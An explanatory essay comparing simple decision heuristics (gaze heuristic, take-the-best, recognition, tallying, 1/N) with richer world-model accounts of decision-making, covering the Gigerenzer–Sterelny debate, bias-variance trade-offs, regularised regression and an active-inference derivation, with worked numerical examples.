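# Fast-and-frugal heuristics and rich world models as accounts of adaptive decision-making

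## What are the two accounts, and what do they disagree about?

People, animals and machines often have to act before they can find out everything that matters. Two accounts explain how they can still decide well. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, and his colleagues hold that good decision-makers rely largely on heuristics, which are simple rules that use a few dependable features of the surroundings and ignore the rest. Kim Sterelny, an Australian philosopher, replies that predators, rivals and liars make those features unreliable, so many decisions require a lot of information and favour a richer internal model of the world. The dispute developed in psychology and the study of animal minds, but it also matters for robots and other artificial agents, whose designers face the same choice.

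A baseball outfielder chasing a fly ball shows the contrast. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe the catch in two ways. In the version they take from the biologist Richard Dawkins, the player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Something in the brain takes in the ball's speed and angle, the wind, the spin and the air resistance, works out where the ball will land, and sends the player there. In the version they prefer, the player follows the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the player looks at it, starts running, and adjusts the running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant.

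A little geometry explains why this works. Let *h* be the ball's height above the player's eyes, *d* its horizontal distance from the player, and θ the angle between the line of sight and the ground. Then

*d* = *h* / tan θ

If the player holds θ fixed, *d* shrinks in step with *h*, and both reach zero when the ball comes down to eye level. The player therefore gets to the ball without knowing in advance where it will come down. *Paradoxical popups* (2008), a paper on why certain high flies are hard to catch, says that experiments support some optical rule of this general kind in human fielders.

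### Bounded rationality and the 1999 programme

The simple-rule account grew out of the work of the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economists in the 1950s often modeled people as knowing all their options, attaching a probability and a value to every outcome, and picking the best option. Simon thought no real organism could do this, so he proposed bounded rationality, a theory of how agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power reach their goals.

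Simon's best-known rule is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. For example, a tenant who wants two bedrooms for under €1,200 a month might take the first flat that qualifies without viewing the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that Simon also used the word loosely, for anything short of optimising. The narrow sense is more useful because it names a procedure that researchers could test.

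Economists had another way to bring in limits. They held that the tenant should keep looking until the expected benefit of one more viewing no longer justifies what the tenant gives up for it. To work this out, the tenant would have to know what further viewings are likely to turn up and what opportunities they would use up. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, object that such a calculation can demand more of the mind than the unlimited rationality it was meant to replace.

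Simon's other contribution was to insist that mind and environment be analysed together. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that one could start with either the organism or its environment. He started with the organism and promised a sequel on the environment. The sequel, published a year later, proposed that environments have properties that let an organism choose in simpler ways (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*). Simon later compared mind and environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because studying one blade can't explain how scissors cut. He was not entirely consistent about this. In *A double-edged metaphor*, Petracca finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's work, and only one gives proper weight to both mind and environment. Of the other two, one emphasizes the mind's limits and the other the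 environment.

Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group, at the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition in Berlin, took up the two-bladed version in their 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. Its first chapter, Gigerenzer and Todd's *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, opens with a doctor who must quickly sort heart-attack patients into high and low risk. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues had designed a decision tree for this task. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the doctor classes the patient as high risk without asking anything more. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old counts as low risk. An older patient is high risk if the heart shows sinus tachycardia, an abnormally fast beat, and low risk otherwise. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* that this tree classified patients more accurately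 than some rather complex statistical methods.

In the example, blood pressure, age and tachycardia are cues, which are observable features that imperfectly indicate a state of the world relevant to the decision. The tree is a heuristic because it ignores some of the available information by design, so its age question doesn't distinguish a patient of 63 from one of 90. A heuristic is fast and frugal when it has explicit rules for searching for cues, stopping the search and deciding, and when following those rules takes little information or computation. The group's most studied rule, take-the-best, chooses between two options using the most valid cue that distinguishes them.

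"Valid" has an exact meaning here. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and uses as a cue whether a city has a team in the top football league. In 100 pairs of cities, say, the cue separates 40, because one city has a team and the other has none. If the city with the team is the larger in 34 of those 40, then

cue validity = correct inferences / possible inferences = 34 / 40 = 0.85

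The calculation excludes the other 60 pairs. A cue with high validity can therefore be of little use if it rarely distinguishes between the options.

Ecological rationality is the degree to which a decision rule achieves its user's goals in a given environment. For example, Norway rats prefer food that they have smelled on the breath of other rats. This rule works well where the food other rats eat is mostly safe, but it could kill a rat in a cellar where someone has laid slow-acting poison. Because a rule's success depends on the environment, Gigerenzer's school does not call any heuristic rational or irrational in itself.

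A world model is an internal representation that an agent can use to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A visitor to a town might follow a rule such as "left at the church, right at the bank". If roadworks close the street by the church, a resident with a mental model of the town's streets can work out where a turning they have never taken would lead.

### Small worlds and uncertainty

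Gigerenzer's case against optimising rests on a distinction that he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, the decision-maker knows every state that could come about, what each action would lead to in each state, and how probable each state is. There the best choice is a matter of arithmetic. For each action *a*, the agent adds up the value *u* of its outcome in every state *s*, weighted by the probability *p* of that state:

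expected utility of *a* = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

and takes the action with the highest total. Roulette is a small world. A one-euro bet on a single number, at a wheel with 37 pockets, wins 35 euros with probability 1/37 and loses the euro with probability 36/37. If money is all that counts, the bet is worth minus 2.7 cents, and no rule of thumb can improve on that sum.

Savage gave two examples of problems outside small worlds, planning a picnic and playing chess, which fall outside for different reasons. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic, let alone put a probability on it. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty and distinguished it from risk, where the probabilities are known. The rules of chess fix every legal move, but there are something like 10^120 possible games, too many for any machine to examine. Such problems are called intractable. Finding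 the shortest tour of 50 cities is also intractable, because there are about 3 × 10^62 routes, but a traveller who always goes to the nearest unvisited city will do tolerably well without comparing them.

Gigerenzer treats uncertainty and intractability together, as the conditions in which heuristics are most useful, but they affect world models differently. Under uncertainty, as at the picnic, the model itself is in doubt. In chess, nobody can compute the best move, but a player has a perfect model of what each move does to the board. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched many moves ahead with such a model and used approximate scores to judge the positions where its search ran out, so it combined a world model with heuristics. Intractability is therefore a reason not to optimise, but it would take a further argument to show that it is also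 a reason not to model.

Another problem is that people sometimes lack information because someone else has an interest in hiding it, as when a used-car seller hides a fault from a buyer. Sterelny's argument starts from situations like this.

### Three meanings of "rich"

Critics of simple heuristics tend to ask for something richer, and the word covers three things that an agent can have separately.

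One is **more cues**. The outfielder might attend to the crack of the bat and the wind as well as the angle of gaze. Sterelny calls a well-organised version of this robust tracking, which means following a feature of the world through several cues, so that the agent is not misled if one is lost or faked. An agent can do this without predicting anything, for example by just counting the cues on each side.

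Another is **a predictive model**. A fielder with a model of how balls fly can predict where the ball will land and whether sprinting now would get them there in time. A model can work with little data. For example, a driver who uses speed and road surface to judge how far the car would slide under hard braking is using a model with two inputs.

The most demanding is **planning**, which means choosing an action by using a world model to compare possible futures. The outfielder might compare diving for the catch, which risks letting the ball get past, with hanging back to take it on the bounce. A fielder who predicts the landing point and runs to it is using a model but doing hardly any planning.

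Sterelny's idea of a decoupled representation, an internal state that carries information without being tied to one response, falls between these. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a review of Sterelny's book, contrasts a frog with an animal that recognises a fruit tree. The sensory state that makes the frog snap at a fly only ever leads to snapping, while the other animal may go to the tree for shade when it is hot and climb it for food when it is hungry. Recognising the tree can therefore serve many purposes, as a representation used in planning must, but it does not yet involve a prediction. Sterelny treats these as separate steps. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, reports that Sterelny connects reasoning from means to ends with a further capacity, preference, and finds its clearest cases in games like bridge and chess. Evidence that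 an animal needs several cues is therefore not evidence that it plans, though many arguments on both sides treat it as if it were.

### Three questions

The dispute also mixes up three questions: how people and animals decide, which method performs better in which environment, and how engineers should build an artificial agent.

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) summarise the ABC group's thesis as two claims, that simple heuristics work surprisingly well and that people widely use them. Either could be true without the other. In the group's work on investment, for example, researchers asked people which companies they had heard of and built portfolios of the most familiar ones, which matched and often beat those of professional stock pickers. Todd and Gigerenzer added that this brief trial did not prove that anyone picks shares that way. Showing what people do requires evidence about the process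 itself, and here an account that specifies the steps has an advantage. Collins points out in a blog post, *The power of heuristics*, that a model that treats catching a ball as an optimisation problem predicts only where the player ends up, while the gaze heuristic also has implications for how the player runs there.

Todd and Gigerenzer suggest that the heart-attack tree could describe how an unaided doctor thinks or go into an emergency-room machine. They also mention that such trees are easy to use but can take a lot of computation to construct. This matters for the design question because an engineer may be willing to do that computation once, in advance, while an animal could not.

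Roboticists have tried several designs for the outfielder's problem. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) draws on the gaze heuristic for a simulated robot that moves along a line to meet a falling ball. *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) compares two controllers for a mobile robot with a lacrosse head on its arm. One plans with a model of the dynamics and recalculates its movements as the ball flies. It needs almost no training data and copes well with the robot's physical limits, but it can require a lot of computation and performs worse when its model is inaccurate. The other learns its behaviour directly. A learned controller like this fits neither account neatly, because it can work without an explicit model and still be far from frugal.

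### What each side grants

Both camps hold more moderate positions than the ones their opponents sometimes attack. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe every heuristic as a bet on the structure of the environment, and accept that it fails in the wrong environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) expect heuristics to explain a large proportion of people's inferences and choices, but deny that they handle all of cognition.

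Sterelny gives simple mechanisms a large role. *Thought in a hostile world* (Sterelny 2003) presents thought as a response to threat from competitors who lie, hide and seem other than they are, but it begins with what he calls detection systems, in which one cue triggers one response. Some ants, for example, carry a dead nestmate out of the nest because they detect oleic acid, which a decaying ant gives off. In *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a critical notice of the book, Browne explains that such systems work remarkably well, with minimal resources, in stable and transparent environments, where cues correspond reliably to what matters. They are brittle where other organisms pollute the information. Even there, on Spurrett's account, Sterelny predicts that selection favours more elaborate control only if the gains outweigh the drawbacks and the means are available.

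In *Cognitive Load and Human Decision*, Sterelny argues that much human decision-making carries a high informational load, meaning that a good choice depends on information that is hard to get, hard to interpret, or both. (He calls this "cognitive load", a term psychologists usually reserve for strain on working memory.) He does not think that all such decisions need general intelligence. Where the kind of information needed stays the same over evolutionary time, natural selection can equip agents in advance to pick it up.

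The remaining disagreement is partly about how many of the decisions that matter to an agent resemble the ant's and how many resemble the car buyer's. The rest is about what an agent should do when other agents are involved. Sterelny wrote that "catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," and predicted that rules of thumb would go wrong with the liar. Hertwig and colleagues quote this line but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that other people are harder to predict than falling balls, and that the greater the uncertainty, the better simple rules tend to do compared with complex ones.

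## How do fast-and-frugal heuristics work, and when does ignoring information improve accuracy?

Hertwig and colleagues' view that uncertainty favours simple rules draws on a series of comparisons between heuristics and statistical methods. The best known tested how well each method could identify which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A heuristic that bases its choice on a single fact did about as well as multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining many facts into one estimate. In later comparisons, which tested predictions for cases outside the data used to fit the methods, the heuristic was often more accurate.

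Gigerenzer's school calls such results less-is-more effects, which Gigerenzer and Brighton define as cases in which more information or computation lowers accuracy, even if it takes no extra time or effort. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that people accept a slightly worse answer to save time and effort. How far the stronger claim holds depends a good deal on which methods the heuristic is compared with.

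### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set out take-the-best as a procedure for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. The person works from memory, with cues that have yes-or-no answers, and follows three rules:

1. Search rule: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which one option has a positive value and the other does not.
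3. Decision rule: infer that the option with the positive value scores higher.

If no cue distinguishes the options, the person guesses. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tried the procedure on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. The table gives each cue's validity, the share of city pairs it distinguishes, and its values for Hamburg and Cologne.

| Cue | Validity | Pairs distinguished | Hamburg | Cologne |
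|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | yes | yes |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | 30% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | 34% | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | 51% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | no | no |
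| In the former East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | no | no |

Someone judging whether Hamburg or Cologne has more people can't decide using the first four cues, because the two cities have the same value on each. The fifth cue is whether a city is a state capital. Hamburg is and Cologne isn't, so the person stops there and picks Hamburg, which is right (1.65 million people against 0.95 million). The person never checks the next cue, which would have pointed to Cologne.

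The same procedure goes wrong with Essen and Dortmund. Neither is the national capital and both have been exposition sites, but only Dortmund had a team in the top league. Take-the-best therefore picks Dortmund as the larger city, but Essen had about 28,000 more people.

The national-capital cue is never wrong, because Berlin is the largest city, but it applies to only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs.

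Psychologists call a rule like this noncompensatory because once a cue has decided the choice, no number of less valid cues on the other side can outweigh it. A linear rule, by contrast, gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights on each side, so several minor cues can together outweigh a major one.

### Recognition, tallying and 1/N

The recognition heuristic is even simpler, and in the 1996 procedure it comes before any search for cues. If a person has heard of only one of two options, they infer that it scores higher. This works only when recognition correlates with the quantity being judged. Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked 26 undergraduates in Chicago which German cities they recognised, and the recognised city was larger in about 80% of the comparisons with an unrecognised one. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a validity of 0.86 for using recognition to judge the population of Swiss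 cities, but only 0.51, about chance, for judging their distance from Interlaken.

The heuristic has an odd consequence. Suppose someone recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs they recognise exactly one city, and there they are right 80% of the time. In the other pairs they have to guess, so their overall accuracy is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

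A person who recognises every city, but again knows nothing else, has to guess every time and gets 50%. Knowledge of other cues narrows the difference and can remove it. The less-is-more effect remains as long as recognition is a better guide than whatever the person uses when both names are familiar. In the 1996 simulation, take-the-best was most accurate, at about 77% correct, for people who did not recognise all the cities.

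Tallying uses all the cues but weights them equally, ignoring how well each one predicts. A person counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more. Hamburg and Cologne have five each, so a person who tallies has to guess. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and others showed in the 1970s that equal weights often predict almost as well as the weights from multiple regression, and sometimes better. According to early studies that Gigerenzer and Brighton review, this happens when the outcome is hard to predict (the cues account for half the variation or less), when there are ten or fewer cases for each cue, and when the cues are correlated with each other.

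The 1/N rule applies the same idea to allocation by dividing money equally among the N options available. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the optimal way to balance risk and return in a portfolio, then used 1/N for his own retirement savings. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 1/N with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods chose each month's portfolio using the previous ten years of data, whereas 1/N used no past data. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return, fifth on another, and second on how little trading it needed.

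### The contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest methods that would beat take-the-best, and tested five of the suggestions. Two were tallying and multiple regression. A third, weighted tallying, counts each positive cue in proportion to its validity. The other two were linear models that also subtract points for negative values, one with equal weights and one weighted by validity. Because real people know only some of the facts, the researchers simulated people with 504 states of knowledge, 500 people in each. At one extreme, the simulated people had heard of none of the cities, and at the other they knew every cue value for all 83. Each simulated person answered all 3,403 questions, giving about 858 million answers for each method.

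| Method | Correct, average over all states of knowledge | Correct, when all cue values of recognised cities are known |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Linear model weighted by validity | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Linear model with equal weights | 62.1% | 62.2% |

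Take-the-best was practically as accurate as the other three top methods, but it needed only 5.9 cue values for an average question. The integrating methods used all 20 (nine cues and recognition for each of two cities).

The two lowest-ranked linear models lost because they often scored a city the person knew below one they had never heard of. This happened because most cities have more negative cue values than positive ones, and it had little to do with complexity. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein also gave both models the recognition rule, the gap disappeared.

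The contest also didn't require either method to learn from some cities and then judge others, which is the hardest part of prediction. The experimenters calculated the regression weights from the actual populations of all 83 cities, then asked about the same cities. This helped regression, but take-the-best also had help, because its cue order came from the validities in the full set.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared multiple regression, tallying and take-the-best on 20 problems from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One problem was to say which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half of the cases and then predicted the other half. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression matched the cases it had learned from better than tallying or take-the-best did, but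 predicted new cases less accurately than either. Take-the-best predicted new cases most accurately and used 2.4 cues on average, while the other two used 7.7. Before presenting these results, the group asked the audience to guess them. Experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to be five to ten percentage points less accurate than regression, and nobody guessed that it would be the most accurate.

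This comparison used ordinary regression, which picks the weights that fit the training cases most closely. It was not regularised, so nothing limited the extreme weights that a small sample might produce by chance.

Nick Chater and colleagues later compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when it learned from more. However, Chater's group tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton repeated the comparison using only cities the methods had not learned from, take-the-best predicted more accurately than the others at every sample size. A wider analysis of 20 data sets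 found the same pattern in most of them.

Gigerenzer and Brighton plot these learning curves against those of five other methods: a perceptron that amounts to logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method, the tree-building programs C4.5 and CART, and a more elaborate version of take-the-best. The tree-building programs normally prune their trees, which is a form of regularisation. Gigerenzer and Brighton don't mention regularising the perceptron's weights.

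The elaborate version of take-the-best is the most instructive comparison because it differs from the ordinary version in only one respect. Ordinary take-the-best ranks the cues once, by their validity over all pairs. The elaborate version picks the best cue, sets aside the pairs that this cue decides, and then finds the best cue for the remaining pairs. This takes account of overlap between cues. For example, having a university might be a good sign of size in general but useless for pairs of cities that the football cue leaves undecided. The elaborate version always fits the training cases at least as well as the ordinary version. On new cities, however, it did no better than the neural network and the trees, and worse than ordinary take-the-best. The advantage of ordinary take-the-best here therefore has to do with ignoring how the cues depend on one another.

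### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the advantage with a standard result in statistics. Imagine training a method many times, each time on a new sample from the same source, and using it to predict new cases. Its average squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the true value and the method's average prediction across all those samples. Variance is how much the prediction varies from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation in the cases themselves, which no method can predict.

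For example, a baker might want to forecast sales on market days. The shop sells an average of 100 loaves on ordinary days and 105 on market days, but the baker doesn't know these averages. Daily sales vary around them with a standard deviation of 12 loaves, so the noise variance is 12² = 144. The baker has records for 20 days, four of them market days.

One option is to ignore the market and average all 20 days. This forecast is 101 on average, so its bias is −4 and its squared bias is 16. Its variance is 144/20 = 7.2. The other option is to average only the four market days. This forecast has no bias, but its variance is 144/4 = 36.

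| Forecast for a market day | From 20 days of records | From 200 days of records |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all days | 16 + 7.2 + 144 = 167.2 | 16 + 0.7 + 144 = 160.7 |
| Average of market days only | 0 + 36 + 144 = 180 | 0 + 3.6 + 144 = 147.6 |

With 20 days of records, the baker forecasts sales more accurately by ignoring the market, even though it affects sales, because four market days are too few to estimate the size of the effect. With 200 days, including the market gives the better forecast, because the added data reduce that forecast's variance while the bias of the simple forecast stays the same.

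Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same point with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree four) best predicted the rest of the year. They then invented a place where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree three. There, a curve of degree two predicted better than one of degree ten, even though only the degree-ten curve could take the right shape.

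Take-the-best learns only two things from a sample, which way each cue points and how the cues rank. Small changes in the sample often leave the top of that ranking unchanged. The weights in a regression all depend on one another, so when two cues overlap, a few unusual cases can shift weight from one to the other. In simulations where Gigerenzer and Brighton knew the true pattern, almost all of the difference between take-the-best and its elaborate version came from variance. The formula applies a little less exactly to choices between two cities than to loaves, because a mistaken estimate matters there only if it puts the cities in the wrong order.

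A heuristic's advantage should therefore be greatest when samples are small and outcomes are noisy, and researchers have found roughly this. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied how fast people or machines could learn single-cue rules, rules like take-the-best, and tallying from experience. Across 63 data sets, a few training cases were enough for substantial progress.

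### When one cue can stand in for all of them

No method of prediction from experience is reliable everywhere. *Cognitive success*, a paper on how to justify norms of reasoning, traces this point to David Hume and notes that researchers in machine learning and formal learning theory have since proved versions of it. Take-the-best is therefore reliable only in some environments, and there are some exact results on which ones suit it.

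The best known concerns the weights of a linear rule. Suppose the cues have weights *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, in the same order in which take-the-best uses them. The weights are noncompensatory if each one exceeds the sum of all the later ones:

*w*ᵢ > *w*ᵢ₊₁ + *w*ᵢ₊₂ + … + *w*ₙ

The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 satisfy this. If the first cue favours option A and the other three favour option B, the linear rule gives A 8 points and B 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so it chooses A, as take-the-best does. The two rules agree on every pair because the later cues combined can't outweigh the first cue that distinguishes the options. Anyone using the linear rule could therefore ignore those later cues and make the same choices.

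With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 the condition fails. B now gets 6 points and A gets 4, so the linear rule picks B while take-the-best still picks A. But the two rules contradict each other in only two of the 40 ways that two options can differ on four yes-or-no cues, leaving aside which option is called A. In three more, the linear rule ends in a tie. Some patterns are more frequent than others in practice, but the count shows that take-the-best can track a linear rule quite closely even when the weights don't meet the condition.

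In *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, Simsek (2013) examined how often real data make decisions this easy. Besides noncompensatory weights, she considered dominance and cumulative dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on some, so any sensible weighting picks it. Under cumulative dominance, an option may be worse on some cues, but its running count never falls behind as the cues are tallied from the heaviest down. For example, if A has only the first cue and B has only the third, A wins under any weights that decline down the list. Simsek found all three structures to be common in 51 natural environments, which allows some simple rules to match the accuracy of a linear rule with less information.

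All this concerns agreement with a linear rule, and that rule may itself be wrong. A second condition, which Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon published in 2006, says when take-the-best is the best possible method. The cues must be independent of each other once one knows which option is larger, and their validities *v* must fall steeply enough:

log(*v*ᵢ / (1 − *v*ᵢ)) > the sum of log(*v*ₖ / (1 − *v*ₖ)) over all later cues *k*

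Validities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55 would satisfy this condition, but the German city cues fall far short of it. For the exposition cue, which has a validity of 0.91, the left-hand side is 2.3. On the right-hand side, the football and Intercity cues alone add up to 3.2, and all the later cues together to 6.7. If the cues were independent, a good statistician would let the football and Intercity cues together override the exposition cue. Take-the-best still performed competitively on these cities, so this condition can't be the reason.

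Even where such a condition holds, take-the-best may not be the best method to learn. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory validities, which looks ideal for take-the-best, but the elaborate version of the rule predicted better than the plain one. In a second environment, the cues worked like exam questions of increasing difficulty, where anyone who can answer a hard question can answer all the easier ones, and plain take-the-best predicted better. Plain take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and almost all the difference came from variance. The exact conditions therefore show when the rule can represent the right answer, but not how well a person or program will learn it from a limited sample.

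### Who chooses the cues?

Take-the-best seems to need very little computation once someone has supplied a short list of relevant cues, the direction in which each one points, and their order. A critic might suspect that working these out takes most of the intelligence.

The suspicion is mostly wrong about the cue order. The Minimalist rule in the 1996 contest goes through the cues in random order but otherwise works like take-the-best. It was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than take-the-best on average, and about 4 points less accurate when the simulated person recognised every city and knew everything about it. In the 20-problem comparison, take-the-best also had to learn its cue order from the training cases.

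Sometimes the situation determines the order in which cues are checked. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe red deer stags in the rutting season, which first roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has given way. Fighting is the most reliable test of strength, but it comes last because the stags hear each other before they meet. For people who don't yet know which cues are good in a new task, Gigerenzer and Brighton mention the cautious alternative of looking until two cues favour the same option. This rule does well when cues take little effort to look up.

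The choice of cues is harder to dismiss. Gigerenzer and Goldstein picked nine facts that an informed person would connect with large cities, from the countless facts one could collect about a German town. The methods in the contest never had to search that larger set. This helped all of them, so it doesn't explain why take-the-best kept up with regression. But it limits what the contests can show about a mind or a robot that starts without such a list.

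How researchers prepared the data may also have favoured the heuristics. In the usual version of the 20 problems, they split every measurement at its median, so houses of 90 and 300 square metres might both count as "large". Take-the-best and tallying lose little from this, but a regression could have used the exact measurements.

### Do regularised models close the gap?

The baker can improve on both forecasts by combining the average for market days with the average for ordinary days. With 20 days of records, the midpoint between the two averages has a squared bias of 6.25 and a variance of 11.25, so the total error is 161.5, compared with 167.2 for ignoring the market and 180 for relying on market days alone. With 200 days, the baker should give the market-day average more weight. A weight of 0.88 brings the error to 147.2, just below the 147.6 for market days alone.

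Regularised models do this systematically. Ridge regression, one of the most common, chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the model responds less to the peculiarities of its sample. In Bayesian terms, the penalty acts as a prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing the data, and a larger θ means a stronger belief.

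*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) puts heuristics and regression on a single scale. Its first model is a ridge regression with the direction of each cue fixed in advance. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become more equal. The choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the model becomes tallying in the limit of an infinitely strong prior. When the prior has no force, the model is essentially a regression with the signs fixed.

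A second model leads to take-the-best. Its prior reduces the influence of the sample's correlations between cues but leaves each cue's own relation to the outcome unchanged. When the prior is at full strength, a cue's weight depends only on its validity. Parpart and colleagues then add a decision rule. If the model follows the cue with the strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best, and if it follows the majority of the signals, the result is tallying. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues, but the reliance on a single cue comes from the added rule.

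They tested both models on the 20 problems from 1999. For every problem and every training sample size they tried, the best predictions came from somewhere in the middle of the scale. They also repeated the older comparison on one problem, predicting house prices. Take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training cases, but regression did better after 100.

Parpart and colleagues conclude that throwing information away is rarely if ever optimal, and that heuristics do well because they approximate a sensible prior. The evidence supports them for these problems: take-the-best and tallying beat a method that relied too heavily on its sample, but lost to one that relied on it to the right degree. Gigerenzer and Brighton had already mentioned ridge regression as an example of useful bias, so the two sides agree about the statistics. These results contradict the stronger reading of less-is-more,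 that ignoring the extra information is better than using it well.

Heuristics can still be useful despite this comparison. The curves show that an intermediate strength of prior works best, but a person with 20 cases also has to work out which strength to use, and can misjudge it. The intermediate models also require looking up every cue. A Bayesian model is guaranteed to strike the right balance only if its assumptions about the world are correct, and one can't take that for granted under uncertainty. Simsek's study also gives reason not to expect large gains over simple rules, because such rules could match the accuracy of its regularised linear rule.

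Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022) found a practical use for the connection in *Robust priors for regularized regression*. Ridge regression pulls all weights towards zero, which is a strange starting point when there is good reason to think the cues matter. They replaced zero with the weights a heuristic implies. For tallying these are equal weights, and for take-the-best each weight is double the next, as in 8, 4, 2, 1. The model starts from the heuristic and moves away from it as far as the data justify.

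On the 20 problems, with 50 training pairs each, ordinary ridge regression did well overall but got worse when the penalty was too strong, and on an obesity data set it did no better than guessing. The models that started from a heuristic performed well at every penalty strength, because at worst they became the heuristic. The same was true for classifying breast tumours as malignant or benign from nine cell features. These results suggest that a simple rule is a good fallback when data are scarce, and that a learner can move away from it as data accumulate.

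### A derivation from active inference

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, offers a different reason for ignoring cues. Bogdan starts from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. Roughly, this measures how far the agent expects to be from the outcomes it prefers and how uncertain it expects to remain about the world. Bogdan's agent is also unsure how reliable its evidence is. Each new cue gives it information about the world but also shifts its beliefs about that reliability, and Bogdan treats the shift as a penalty. Each further cue adds less information than the one before, so if the agent is unsure enough about its evidence's reliability, the penalty for another cue eventually outweighs the information it adds, and the agent does best to stop.

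Bogdan proves that under a further condition, called Descending Dominance, this agent makes exactly the same choices as someone using take-the-best, and concludes that heuristics and active inference can be two descriptions of one computation. Descending Dominance is the same inequality that Katsikopoulos and Martignon published in 2006. It depends only on how steeply the validities fall, not on uncertainty about reliability. When it holds, an agent that added up all the cues would also choose the option that the best cue favours, so the match with take-the-best doesn't depend on stopping early, the behaviour the theory set out to explain. The theorem also assumes that every cue favours one option or the other, so a person using take-the-best would always decide on the first cue.

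In the simplest version of the theory, early stopping depends heavily on the settings. With yes-or-no cues, Bogdan tried 1,875 combinations of settings and found only 40 in which the agent did best to stop after exactly one cue. In a version with continuous quantities, the agent stops early across a wider range of settings, though generally after several cues. Bogdan has a separate result for tallying with equally valid cues, but the theory's connection to the recognition heuristic, satisficing and decision trees is still a conjecture.

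Bogdan acknowledges that the result disappears if one judges the agent by expected utility instead of expected free energy. An agent that only wants to be right has no reason to count a change in its beliefs about its own reliability as a loss. The theory may describe some agents well, but it doesn't show that ignoring cues makes their answers more accurate. Bias and variance explain how ignoring cues can improve accuracy, and Parpart and colleagues show the limits of that explanation.

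### Learning and testing on the same world

In most of these contests, the researchers split one set of cases at random, trained the methods on one part and tested them on the other. A cue that was valid in one part, such as whether a city had a football club or a railway station, was therefore also valid in the other, apart from chance differences. The sum of bias, variance and noise is likewise an average over samples that are assumed to come from a single unchanging source.

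Low variance no longer offers much protection if the source of the data changes. Suppose a supermarket opens beside the baker's shop and sales on market days drop from 105 loaves to 80. The forecast that ignores the market is now 21 loaves too high on average, and the one based on market days is 25 too high. If sales had jumped to 130 instead, the simple forecast would have been worse, at 29 too low against 25. Which forecast has the larger error depends on the direction of the change, and the old records contain no information about that.

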